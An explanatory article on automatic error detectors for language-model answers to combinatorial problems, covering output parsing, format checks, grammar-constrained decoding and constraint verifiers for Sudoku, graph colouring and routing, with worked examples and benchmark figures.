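# Automatic error detectors for language-model solutions to combinatorial problems: format checks and constraint checks

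## The problems and the ways an answer can be wrong

A combinatorial problem is the task of arranging discrete things (digits in a grid, colours on a map, stops on a delivery round) so that the arrangement obeys fixed rules and, often, minimises some quantity such as distance or expense. Firms meet such problems when they route vans, staff shifts or choose sites for warehouses, and for decades they have relied on special-purpose algorithms to solve them. With a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, a user can instead describe the problem in words and have the model write out a solution. However, the way a model produces text does not guarantee that the solution obeys the rules.

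An automatic error detector takes a problem and a model's output and reports what is wrong with the output. Some detectors, called verifiers, are ordinary programs that apply the problem's rules. Others are language models prompted to look for mistakes. Detectors are needed because even leading models often make mistakes. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on the same 200 business problems, all of them solvable, and the best model produced a solution that broke no rules on only 65% of them.

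### Four problems in miniature

Tang, Nuamah and Belle (2025), in *Lyria*, give standard definitions of three problems that recur throughout this literature. In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9×9 grid with the digits 1 to 9 so that every row, every column and every 3×3 block contains each digit once. Some cells come pre-filled, and those digits must stay. A 4×4 version with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 blocks shows the idea:

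```
1 2 _ 4
_ 4 1 _
_ 1 4 _
4 _ _ 1
```

The blank in the top row has to be 3, and the other blanks follow one by one.

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some pairs of which are joined by lines (edges). In graph colouring, the solver must give each vertex one of *k* colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Suppose there are three colours and four vertices, A, B, C and D, with edges A–B, B–C, A–C and C–D. A, B and C are all joined to one another, so they need three different colours. D is joined only to C, so it can have either of the two colours that C lacks. Adding the edges A–D and B–D would join every pair of vertices, and no colouring with three colours would exist.

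The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. For example, suppose four cities A, B, C and D are the corners of a rectangle, in anticlockwise order, with A and B 3 apart and B and C 4 apart. There are three possible round trips, ignoring direction. A–B–C–D–A follows the edges and has length 14. The other two use both diagonals, which are each 5 long, and have lengths 16 and 18.

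Capacitated vehicle routing is harder, because the solver has to divide the customers among several vehicles as well as put them in order. In the same rectangle, suppose A is the depot, B, C and D are customers who need two crates each, and two vans can carry four crates each. The loop of length 14 no longer works, since one van would have to carry six crates. The best plan sends one van to B and back (length 6) and the other round A–C–D–A (length 12), for a total of 18.

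### From text to verdict

Each of these miniatures is an instance, meaning one concrete problem to solve. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, write an instance as a triple (*X*, *f*, *C*). *X* is the set of all well-formed solutions, good or bad. *C* is a list of constraints *c*₁, …, *c*ₘ, each a test that returns 1 if a solution satisfies it and 0 if not. The objective *f* assigns each solution a number to minimise, such as total distance. A solution is feasible if every constraint returns 1, and optimal if it is feasible and no feasible solution has a lower *f*. Sudoku and colouring with a fixed number of colours have no objective, so any feasible solution is correct.

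A language model, however, produces text and not a member of *X*. Something has to turn the text into a solution, and Liu and colleagues treat this parser as a partial function, that is, a function with no value for some inputs. A proposed solution that nobody has checked yet is a candidate. The whole pipeline is then short:

text → parser (may fail) → constraint tests → objective value

Suppose the model's answer to the van problem is "Van 1: A, D, A. Van 2: A, B, C, A." The parser extracts two lists. The constraint tests confirm that each customer appears once, that both routes start and end at the depot, and that neither van carries more than four crates. The objective is 8 + 12 = 20, while the best plan has length 18. The optimality gap is (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x\**)) / |*f*(*x\**)|, where *x\** is the optimum, which gives 2/18, or about 11%.

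A program should also compute the objective value, because models sometimes misstate it. Tso and colleagues had each model state the objective value of its own solution, then recalculated it from the decisions in that solution. The stated value was wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but gave its cost as 2.3 times the true figure.

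### Four outcomes

Full success aside, an output can end up in one of four places:

- **Unreadable.** The parser finds no solution in the text. This is a format failure.
- **Readable but infeasible.** The text states a solution, and the solution breaks a rule. "Van 1: A, B, C, D, A" is perfectly legible and overloads the van by two crates. This is a constraint violation.
- **Feasible but not optimal.** The plan of length 20 can go out on the road; it just wastes some fuel.
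- **A claim that no solution exists.** There is no candidate to test, only an assertion about the instance.

The first three match the labels "missing", "hallucinatory" and "suboptimal", which *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses to grade models on graph problems. One of its examples shows why a detector should check the solution rather than a summary of it. The task was to find the largest group of authors who had all written papers with one another, and the right answer was a group of four. A small Llama model named four authors who did not form such a group. A grader that compared only group size would have marked the answer correct.

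A model can often produce feasible answers without ever producing an optimal one. On the vehicle-routing tasks in ConstraintBench, GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint 80% of the time but never came within 0.1% of the optimum. Across all six models, the median gap from the optimum among feasible routes was nearly 10%. A single "correct or not" score doesn't distinguish suboptimal answers from infeasible ones. In *Lyria*, for instance, a route counts as correct only if it is the shortest, so a complete tour that is slightly too long gets the same zero for correctness as one that leaves out half the cities. The paper also reports missing cities and excess distance separately, and those are the numbers to use when judging whether the model can follow the rules.

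### Why unreadable and infeasible answers need separate counts

The first two outcomes both leave the user with nothing usable, and Tso and colleagues combine them in their headline figure, the feasibility rate, which is the share of instances for which the output is readable and satisfies all constraints. This rate is a fair measure of usefulness but a poor diagnostic, because the two outcomes have different causes. Of their 1,200 runs, 22 produced no readable solution, and in 18 of those the model had used its entire output allowance on reasoning before it wrote an answer. A larger allowance might fix that, but an error message about overloaded vans would not. The constraint violations had other causes. In project planning, for example, models kept scheduling tasks for fewer periods than the tasks required.

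Counting unreadable outputs as infeasible can even change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13 of the 22 errors and a feasibility rate of 49.0%, just behind the older Claude Opus 4.5, which had 5 errors and a rate of 50.5%. Among only the outputs that a program could read, Opus 4.6 leads by roughly 52.4% to 51.8%. The difference is far too small to show which model is better, and the tasks that exhausted the allowance were probably among the harder ones. Still, a developer who saw only the first pair of rates might look for a decline in reasoning about constraints when the more obvious problem was the length of the deliberation.

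Format errors and constraint violations also have different remedies. In Liu and colleagues' system, a grammar restricts what the model can write so that the output is always readable. A grammar for lists of customers does not keep a van under its load limit, so a separate repair algorithm then removes constraint violations.

The line between format errors and constraint violations depends partly on design. Models in ConstraintBench often packed items into nonexistent bins, and the benchmark records each such bin as a constraint violation. The grammars of Liu and colleagues exclude out-of-range references in advance, which makes the same kind of mistake a format error. Format-error rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both define format errors the same way.

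### Cheap to check, hard to find

Verifiers are attractive because checking whether a solution is feasible is much easier than finding a feasible one. A program can check a graph colouring by going through the list of edges once and comparing the colours at the two ends of each. The verifier in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) does this in a single loop. A graph with 100 vertices has at most 4,950 edges, so the check is instant, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to give those vertices three colours.

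Some algorithms avoid trying all of these, but nobody knows one that is fast on every graph. Graph colouring belongs to a large family of problems, called NP-complete, whose solutions are quick to check. Either all of these problems have fast algorithms or none does, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Whether they do is the P versus NP problem, still open in December 2026. The travelling salesman problem is also NP-complete when the question is whether a tour below a given length exists.

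In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about this hardness. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so as to satisfy a list of three-variable conditions, needs 2^(*cn*) time for some constant *c* > 0. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than that, so little changes for present purposes. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they give nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. For 3-SAT itself, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would become worthwhile only at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show in *ETH is Dead,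 Long Live SH* (2026) that an older, weaker assumption that has not been refuted still rules out any dramatically faster method for three-colouring.

Small instances can still be easy to solve. Tang, Nuamah and Belle used ten cities, which allow 181,440 different round trips, and found the shortest by trying them all. With twenty cities the count is about 6 × 10¹⁶.

That count also shows what a quick check cannot confirm. A tour contains enough information to confirm that it visits every city, but not that it is the shortest, which depends on every other tour. A detector that reports an exact optimality gap therefore needs the optimum from another source, so somebody must have already solved the instance. Tso and colleagues got their optima from Gurobi, a commercial solver that can prove a solution optimal, and discarded any task on which it failed to do so in the time allowed. This is sensible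 for a benchmark, but it limits the benchmark to problems that a user could solve without a language model.

A claim that no solution exists is hard to check for the same reason. One feasible candidate refutes it, but failure to find one does not prove it. Sometimes a short argument can prove it. If the depot in the example had only one van, no plan could serve all three customers in a single trip, because there are six crates and the van holds four. In other cases a solver can extract a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses such cores as evidence for a "no solution" verdict. For the four vertices that all touch one another, the core is the six edges. A core may be large or hard to find, however. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*,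 Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Gurobi for 60 seconds on impossible instances of minor embedding, a problem of fitting one graph inside another, and it certified only 17.2% of them as impossible.

Language models' claims of impossibility deserve little trust without such evidence. Wang and colleagues also tested models on three-colouring, with a mix of solvable and impossible graphs. GPT-5.2 answered "impossible" to nearly everything, so it was right about 99.79% of the impossible graphs but only 5.89% of the solvable ones. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different kind of problem, where the rate of such claims tracked how difficult the problem looked, not whether a solution existed.

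A model can also make the opposite error, correctly judging that a graph is solvable but failing to produce a valid colouring. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that, with eight attempts per graph, correctly classed 95.82% of the solvable graphs as solvable. Yet in a companion test on solvable graphs, only 6.84% of its outputs were valid colourings. Because a valid colouring proves that a graph is solvable, their rule for combining attempts accepts any attempt that passes the verifier, however many others answered "impossible". It uses a majority vote only when none passes.

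### False acceptance and false rejection

A detector can pass a wrong candidate (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that fail. Both rates depend on what the task counts as correct. For example, a verifier that tests only constraints is right to pass the four-city tour of length 16 if the task accepts any complete tour, but passing it is a false acceptance if the task asks for the shortest one. A false acceptance gives the user a wrong answer, while a false rejection discards a correct answer and usually triggers another attempt.

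Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meaning of these terms depends on what counts as a positive. For Stechly and colleagues, a positive is a correct solution, so a false negative is a correct solution that the detector rejects. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) treats the error as the thing to detect, so the same mistake is a false alarm, or false positive. Stechly and colleagues report a very high false negative rate for GPT-4 as a judge of graph colourings, meaning that it rejected nearly every correct colouring. A reader using the other convention would conclude that it accepted nearly every incorrect one. Work on checking computer programs has begun to use plainer terms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (2026) calls a "no" to a correct program a false rejection and a "yes" to a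 buggy one a false acceptance, and *VerifierBench* (2026) also uses "false rejection".

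## Reading the output: the format check

Before a detector can test any rule, it has to turn the model's text into a list or grid that a program can use. Suppose a model gets a travelling salesman instance with six cities, numbered 0 to 5. The prompt asks for a comma-separated list that starts and ends at city 0, inside a code block (text fenced off by three backticks above and below). The model writes this instead:

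```
City 3 is nearest to the start, so I go there first.
**Route:** 0, 3, 1, 5 (far corner), 2, 4, 0
Total distance: 47
```

A person sees a complete tour at once, but a program has to get there in stages.

### The stages of parsing

1. Find the answer. The 3 in the first line and the 47 in the last are not part of the route, so the parser needs a landmark, such as a code block or the word "Route". It also needs a policy for outputs with several candidates. Taking the last one is a sensible default, since models often write a draft first.
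2. Strip the decoration, which here means the asterisks and the label.
3. Split the rest at the commas. This gives seven pieces: "0", "3", "1", "5 (far corner)", "2", "4" and "0".
4. Convert each piece to an integer. Six pieces convert, and "5 (far corner)" does not.
5. Check the length and the index range. A closed tour of six cities has seven entries, each between 0 and 5.
6. Return a structured candidate, such as [0, 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, 0], or a format error that gives the location of the problem: "entry 4: expected an integer, found '5 (far corner)'".

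### Lyria's format rules

In *Lyria*, Tang and colleagues give their detectors one format rule per problem. A Sudoku solution must be a 9×9 matrix with spaces between the cells. A colouring must be a comma-separated list of digits, one per vertex. A route must be a comma-separated list of city numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, with city 0 first and last. The verifier's format result is 0 for a valid format and 1 for an invalid one. When a language model acts as the detector, its prompt specifies the message "Syntax is wrong", with no location.

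The requirement to start and end at city 0 is really a constraint, although Lyria puts it in the format check. A program can read "3, 1, 0, 5, 2, 4, 3" and then test the first and last entries, just as it would test for a missing city. The rule could be defended as notation, because any round trip can be rewritten to begin at city 0, but notation differs between systems. Liu and colleagues define a tour as a list of each city once, with the return to the start implied, so "0, 3, 1, 5, 2, 4" is a complete tour in their system and a syntax error in Lyria.

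Moving such a rule between the two checks changes the reported error rates. Suppose a model produces 100 routes, of which 60 are correct, 4 are gibberish, 20 visit every city but do not start and end at city 0, and 16 start and end at city 0 but skip a city.

| | Rule in the format check | Rule among the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Format failures | 24 | 4 |
| Constraint violations | 16 | 36 |
| Violations as a share of readable outputs | 21% | 37.5% |
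| Feasibility rate | 60% | 60% |

Only the feasibility rate stays the same.

Lyria's graph colouring prompts list the permitted colours, 0 to *k* − 1, under "Correct Syntax", but the verifier's format check accepts extra colours, which are then counted as semantic errors. With one attempt per graph, Mistral 7B's answers had no conflicting edges, yet their average penalised score was 0, the score for using at least as many colours as there are vertices. Apparently the model gave each of the nine vertices its own colour, although the task allowed only three colours. Nearly all of its answers were format failures under the prompts' rule, but the verifier classed them as readable and infeasible.

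The route prompt asks for a list of *n* integers that starts and ends with 0. With ten cities, such a list can name at most nine of them, so no output can follow the instructions and visit every city. GPT-4o-mini's routes left out almost no cities, so it must have disregarded one of the instructions. A format check that enforced the stated length would have rejected every complete closed tour.

### Strict and lenient parsing

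A strict parser accepts only the requested form, while a lenient one tries to recover the answer from anything close to it. On the messy route above, a strict parser stops at the first stage because there is no code block, and it reports a format failure. That report is accurate, but the user loses a good tour.

Lenient parsers can do worse. Suppose a parser finds the line that begins with "Route", splits it at the commas and discards any piece that is not an integer. It returns 0, 3, 1, 2, 4, 0, dropping city 5 without warning because of a stray comment. The constraint check then wrongly rejects the route for omitting city 5, and the error statistics include a constraint violation that never occurred.

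Another lenient parser might collect every number after the word "Route" and discard any outside the range 0 to 5. On this output it discards the 47 and happens to get the right tour. But if the model had written "0, 3, 1, 5, 8, 2, 4, 0", which includes a nonexistent city 8, the same parser would delete the 8 and pass a tour the model never proposed, which is a false acceptance.

It therefore makes sense to be lenient about the answer's location and markup but strict about its contents, since deleting an entry can change a route and deleting asterisks cannot. A simple safeguard is to count the entries before and after conversion and report a format error if the counts differ.

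A common compromise is to parse strictly first, and leniently only if that fails. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026) presents a method for mathematics problems in which the model first writes what it knows about the answer in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. In 3.2% of cases the JSON was malformed, for example because a closing brace was missing. Searching the text for the key fields recovered most of these and left 0.8% unreadable.

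The choice of parser can also determine the result of an experiment. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, had models answer school mathematics problems in JSON and marked an answer wrong unless it had exactly the specified form. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% because only 0.2% of its outputs parsed. The same model scored 86.7% when software forced it to follow the format. Across models, two frequent causes of failure were an explanation before the JSON and a code fence around it. Nguyen and colleagues concede that rejecting a fence may seem harsh, but argue that the prompt did not ask for one and that the scoring must match the enforced format. Their reasoning is consistent, but a lenient parser could have recovered both kinds of answer, so the 0% is very little evidence about Gemma's mathematical ability.

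### Preventing format failures with a grammar

Software can prevent most format failures while the model writes, instead of detecting them afterwards. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a number or a comma. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Before each pick, grammar-constrained decoding rules out the tokens that would break the format.

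The format is written down as a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings. For the six-city instance, the grammar of Liu and colleagues is as follows, where the vertical bar means "or":

```
Answer   → "Route: [" NodeList "], Objective: " Number
NodeList → Node | Node ", " NodeList
Node     → "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5"
```

The last rule depends on the instance. For *n* cities, it lists the numbers 0 to *n* − 1. A pushdown automaton, a simple machine with a current state and a stack of unfinished parts, tracks how far the output has got. At each step, the decoder looks up which tokens the automaton can accept next and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. It then divides each allowed token's original probability by *Z*, the total for all allowed tokens, picks a token and updates the automaton.

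Here are three steps of a route. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each number and each separator is one token.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Allowed | After masking | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Route: [` | `0` 0.60, `A` 0.30, `3` 0.10 | `0` to `5` | `0` 0.86, `3` 0.14 | `0` |
| `Route: [0` | `, ` 0.70, ` →` 0.25, `]` 0.05 | `, ` or `]` | `, ` 0.93, `]` 0.07 | `, ` |
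| `Route: [0, ` | `3` 0.50, `6` 0.40, `0` 0.10 | `0` to `5` | `3` 0.83, `0` 0.17 | `3` |

The mask has blocked a letter, an arrow and a nonexistent city 6, but in the last row it still allows 0, which the route has just visited.

The method works well on the errors it targets. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models whose outputs matched the required structure 78.6% to 92.9% of the time, and enforcing the structure raised all five to 100%. This fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but not failures to carry out the instruction, such as an omitted function call. Outlines, one of the two libraries tested, took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare each format, and four of the five models then generated text 9–13% more slowly. Preparing a separate grammar for every instance could therefore be slow, although route instances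 with the same number of cities can share one.

A grammar helps much less when the model has already been trained on solutions in the required format, as in Liu and colleagues' system, FALCON. When they removed the grammar, the feasibility rate stayed at 100% on both problems they tested. The average optimality gap rose from 0.92% to 0.95% for the travelling salesman problem and from 3.52% to 3.67% for vehicle routing. FALCON also draws at least eight samples per instance, so an occasional unreadable sample probably does little damage.

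### What a grammar cannot guarantee

The string "Route: [0, 3, 3, 3], Objective: 1.0" satisfies the grammar, which doesn't require each city to appear once or the stated distance to be true. To enforce one visit per city, an automaton would need a separate state for every set of cities visited so far, which means 64 states for six cities and over a million for twenty.

For simple tours, a small program running alongside the decoder could do the job with less computation by keeping a list of visited cities and masking them. But Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) point out in *The Format Tax* that masking tokens that immediately break a rule does not ensure that the remaining ones lead to a feasible solution. In Sudoku, a digit can be legal when the model writes it and still leave a later cell with no legal digit, and the decoder cannot go back and change the earlier digit.

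A grammar also doesn't guarantee that the output will finish. Liu and colleagues prove that the string is valid only "upon termination". Their rule for lists has no maximum length, so a model could repeat ", 3" until it hit the token limit, leaving a list with no closing bracket. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, only 88.4% of Qwen3.5-2B's JSON answers to the school mathematics problems parsed, even with the format enforced, probably because the model had to fit its reasoning inside the JSON within a 600-token limit. A grammar could limit a route to the right number of entries, but this would not help if the model used all its tokens on reasoning before it started the list.

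Masking can also turn a detectable format error into a wrong answer that passes the format check. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the correct answer is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000". The grammar blocks the comma, and the model may then continue with "890000". A parser could have removed or reported the comma, but it would accept "890000" because the number is well formed.

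Restricting the output sometimes improves the answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. One model correctly worked out a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". When its answer was restricted to exactly four letters, it wrote "aady". Of the restrictions they tested, this kind gave the most consistent gains, up to 17.4 percentage points. Fixing the length of a route might similarly restore a city that the model included in its working but left out of its answer, but it might also add an arbitrary one.

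### Whether constrained decoding harms reasoning

A grammar whose first symbols are "Route: [" makes the model answer before it has written out any reasoning. *CRANE* (2025) proves that grammars that allow only a final answer limit what a model can compute, and that adding rules for reasoning steps removes the limit. It is less clear whether a grammar does any harm when the model can reason before answering.

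Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested models on mathematics, science and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses clues to deduce who has which attribute. ZebraLogic is the closest of these to the problems considered here, though the model only had to choose among a few options. For models with publicly available weights, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format with a grammar raised the share of outputs in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy was 61.5% for free-form answers.

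*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also suggests that long formatting instructions cause much of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of a set of hard mathematics problems with its provider's built-in JSON mode, but only 34% when the prompt contained a 1,774-character specification of the JSON.

Nguyen and colleagues view enforcement more favourably. They argue that constrained decoding cannot lower accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning are held fixed. Masking divides the probability of the correct string by the *Z* of each step, and no *Z* is greater than 1, so that probability cannot fall. The argument assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer. In their experiments, combining format rules with restrictions on the answer, such as the four-letter rule, generally improved accuracy.

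The disagreement is probably partly about parsing. In the earlier example, where the answer is 89000, imagine that after "89" the model would write ",000" with probability 0.80, "000" with probability 0.15 and "0000" with probability 0.05. Blocking the comma raises the probability of "000" to 0.75 and that of "0000" to 0.25. Accuracy then rises from 15% to 75% under a strict grader, who accepts only "89000", but falls from 95% to 75% under a lenient grader, who also accepts "89,000". Nguyen and colleagues grade strictly. Lee and colleagues use lenient methods to recover answers that do not parse, so their comparison is more relevant to anyone who already has a good lenient parser.

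The effect also varies widely between models. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy on average from format requirements, but GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, another data notation, because it filled the answer field with placeholder text. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found a similar drop in a much larger model, Hermes-4-405B, whose first-attempt accuracy on tasks such as writing out orders and invoices fell from 92.5% to 35.0% under enforcement, although further attempts brought it to 100%. Larger models can evidently lose accuracy too, so it would be unwise to add a grammar without testing it on the model in question.

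The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. Lee and colleagues did this with two calls, one to solve the problem in ordinary text and one to reformat the answer. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in 2, while token use roughly doubled. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a single-call version, which switches the grammar on once the model has finished reasoning and adds fewer than 15 tokens. Lyria's prompts are meant to achieve the same separation without a grammar. They let the model think in any way, provided that it ends with the solution in a code block.

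## Checking the rules of Sudoku, graph colouring and routes

Once the parser returns a grid or a list, the verifier can test it against the problem's rules. Each test below is a short loop that takes a fraction of a second. Writing down every rule is harder, as is identifying which entry is wrong when several conflict.

Tang and colleagues' written definitions of Lyria's verifiers are a useful test case because some of them are incorrect when read literally. The program, which they publish separately, may well be correct.

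### Sudoku

```
for each pre-filled cell (i, j):
    if grid[i][j] ≠ puzzle[i][j]: report (i, j, clue changed)
for each cell (i, j):
    if grid[i][j] is not in 1..9: report (i, j, out of range)
for each row, column and block G:
    for each digit that appears more than once in G:
        report (i, j, type of G) for every cell of G that holds it
```

The last loop checks only for duplicates, but it also detects missing digits, because if a row's nine cells hold different digits from 1 to 9, none can be missing. The range test is needed because a row with a 0 in place of its 9 has no duplicates. For a puzzle with 40 blanks, as in Lyria, the three loops read 41, 81 and 243 cells.

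Here is a 4×4 puzzle with the model's candidate solution beside it. The second row should be 3 4 1 2, but the model swapped the 3 and the 2.

```
puzzle       candidate
1 2 _ 4      1 2 3 4
_ 4 1 _      2 4 1 3
_ 1 4 _      2 1 4 3
4 _ _ 1      4 3 2 1
```

Lyria's verifier reports each Sudoku error as a triple (row, column, type), where type 0 is a row conflict, 1 a column conflict and 2 a block conflict. The definition covers cells that break a constraint, without specifying whether that means every copy of a repeated digit or only the extra ones. If the verifier lists every copy, the candidate produces eight triples:

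| Conflict | Triples |
|---|---|
| Two 2s in column 1 | (2, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1) |
| Two 3s in column 4 | (2, 4, 1), (3, 4, 1) |
| Two 2s in the top-left block | (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) |
| Two 3s in the top-right block | (1, 3, 2), (2, 4, 2) |

The triples involve six cells, only two of which are wrong. Both mistakes are in the same row, but no row conflict appears. The wrong cells, (2, 1) and (2, 4), each appear twice and the others once, which is a useful hint but won't always identify the mistakes. The clues give firmer evidence. The 2 at (1, 2) was part of the puzzle, so the other 2 in its block must be the mistake. Neither 2 in column 1 is a clue, so that conflict alone does not show which one to change.

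The triples also depend on a numbering convention. Lyria's verifier definition numbers rows and columns from 1, while the prompt for its LLM-based detector numbers them from 0. A model that read the verifier's (2, 1) as zero-based would change the third row's second cell, which holds a correct clue.

A more serious gap is that the written rules have no equivalent of the first loop. The correctness formula requires nine different digits from 1 to 9 in every row, column and block, and the prompt for the LLM-based detector states much the same conditions. Neither requires the given digits to stay. Exchanging 1 and 2 throughout the correct solution gives this grid:

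```
2 1 3 4
3 4 2 1
1 2 4 3
4 3 1 2
```

The grid obeys every row, column and block rule, but it changes five of the nine clues. A verifier that followed the written rules would accept it and the other 287 valid 4×4 grids, although only one grid solves the puzzle. A model could then pass every test by returning the same memorised grid each time.

Two details suggest that the omission is only in the text. The prompt for solving a puzzle includes an instruction to fill in the missing numbers. Lyria's crossover step, which combines two candidates, also relies on every reported error being in a cell that was originally blank. This holds only if the verifier leaves clues out of its report, because a plain duplicate check lists the clue at (1, 2). In any case, the omission cannot have inflated the single-attempt results, because none of the four models Tang and colleagues tested produced a valid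 grid in one attempt.

### Graph colouring

```
if the list does not have one entry per vertex: format failure
for each vertex v:
    if colour[v] is not in 0..k-1: report (v, colour not allowed)
for each edge (u, v):
    if colour[u] = colour[v]: report (u, v, colour[u])
```

Checking a colouring takes one step per vertex and one per edge. Lyria gives the graph as a table with a "y" or "n" for each pair of vertices, so every edge appears twice. A program that reads the whole table will report each conflict twice unless it skips half the entries.

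Consider five vertices with edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–0 and 0–2, three colours, and the candidate 0, 1, 0, 2, 1.

| Edge | Colours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0, 1 | fine |
| 1–2 | 1, 0 | fine |
| 2–3 | 0, 2 | fine |
| 3–4 | 2, 1 | fine |
| 4–0 | 1, 0 | fine |
| 0–2 | 0, 0 | conflict |

The only conflict is on edge 0–2, and it can be fixed by giving vertex 0 colour 2, since the neighbours of vertex 0 use only colours 0 and 1. Vertex 2 has neighbours with colours 0, 1 and 2, so no colour is free for it, and a model that changes it will only move the conflict to another edge. A report that names only the edge does not show which vertex to change. The verifier could add the free colours for each vertex by checking the neighbours of both once.

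An edge loop like that of Stechly and colleagues needs a colour test as well, because on its own it would pass a colouring that gives every vertex its own colour. Lyria therefore reports an "excess colours count" alongside the list of conflicting edges, and describes it as the number of distinct colours beyond the permitted *k*. However, its formula subtracts *k* from the length of the list of colours, including repeats. For the candidate above, this gives 5 − 3 = 2, although the candidate uses exactly the three permitted colours. With Lyria's nine vertices and three colours, every complete colouring would have an excess of 6, so the checker could never report a colouring as free of errors.

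This is probably a mistake in the notation. An appendix to the first version of the paper (July 2025) defines a separate measure, "excess color usage", as the number of distinct colours minus *k*. In that version, Tang and colleagues report an average excess of 0 for three of the four models, which would be impossible if the measure counted list entries. The current version drops this measure but keeps the faulty formula for the detector.

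The remaining model, Mistral 7B, has an average excess of 12 colours on single attempts. Nine vertices can use at most nine colours, which is an excess of six, so neither formula can give 12 for a list of the right length. Either the figure is a mistake or Mistral's lists ran well past nine entries and still passed the format check. The second explanation is plausible for a small model that keeps counting upwards, and it would also explain why its colourings have no conflicts. The pseudocode tests the length first because an edge loop reads only the first nine entries and ignores the rest.

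Even the corrected count is a weaker test than the one in the pseudocode. The list 0, 1, 0, 5, 1 uses three distinct colours, so its excess is 0, but 5 is not an allowed colour. The user can fix this by renaming 5 to 2 if the colours are only labels, but the candidate is unusable if the colours stand for three particular radio frequencies or exam slots.

The count can also be negative, as the prompt for the LLM-based detector gives "-1" as the report for a candidate that uses one colour fewer than allowed. A detector should not list this as an error, because using fewer colours breaks no rule and Lyria's correctness formula accepts it. A positive excess could never occur under this prompt, because extra colours are already treated as syntax errors.

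### Single tours

```
set count[c] = 0 for every city c
for each entry c of the route except the last:
    count[c] = count[c] + 1
missing  = cities with count 0
repeated = cities with count above 1
if the first and last entries differ: report (not closed)
```

With five cities, numbered 0 to 4, the candidate 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 0 gives these counts:

| City | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
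| Visits | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The route omits city 1 and visits city 2 twice. It has six entries, the right number for a closed tour of five cities, so checking only its length would miss the error. Checking for missing and repeated cities takes one step per entry and one per city.

Lyria's verifier reports missing cities and excess distance (the route's distance minus that of the shortest tour), but not repeated cities. This loses little when the list has the right number of entries, since every repeat then displaces another city. But the seven-entry route 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 1, 0 visits every city and goes to city 2 twice. Lyria's report shows no missing cities and some excess distance, as it would for a legal tour that is too long. Lyria would not count this route as correct, because the correctness formula tests the number of entries, but the error report does not show why. One of Lyria's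 repair steps replaces repeated cities with missing ones, so the program must identify repeats somewhere.

Like the optimality gap, the excess distance requires the length of the shortest tour, which a user would not normally have. The LLM-based detector is prompted for the same length, so it would have to solve the instance to check the answer.

The other problem is that a route can be shorter than the shortest tour if it leaves out a city. Suppose the five cities have these coordinates:

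| City | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (0, 0) | (0, −4) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 0) |

The shortest tour is 0, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, with length 4 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 = 20. The faulty candidate 0, 2, 3, 2, 4, 0 is shorter, with length 4 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 18, because it skips city 1. Lyria's report would be ({1}, −2), and the −2 alone would make the faulty route look better than the shortest tour. A detector should therefore compare distances only when no city is missing.

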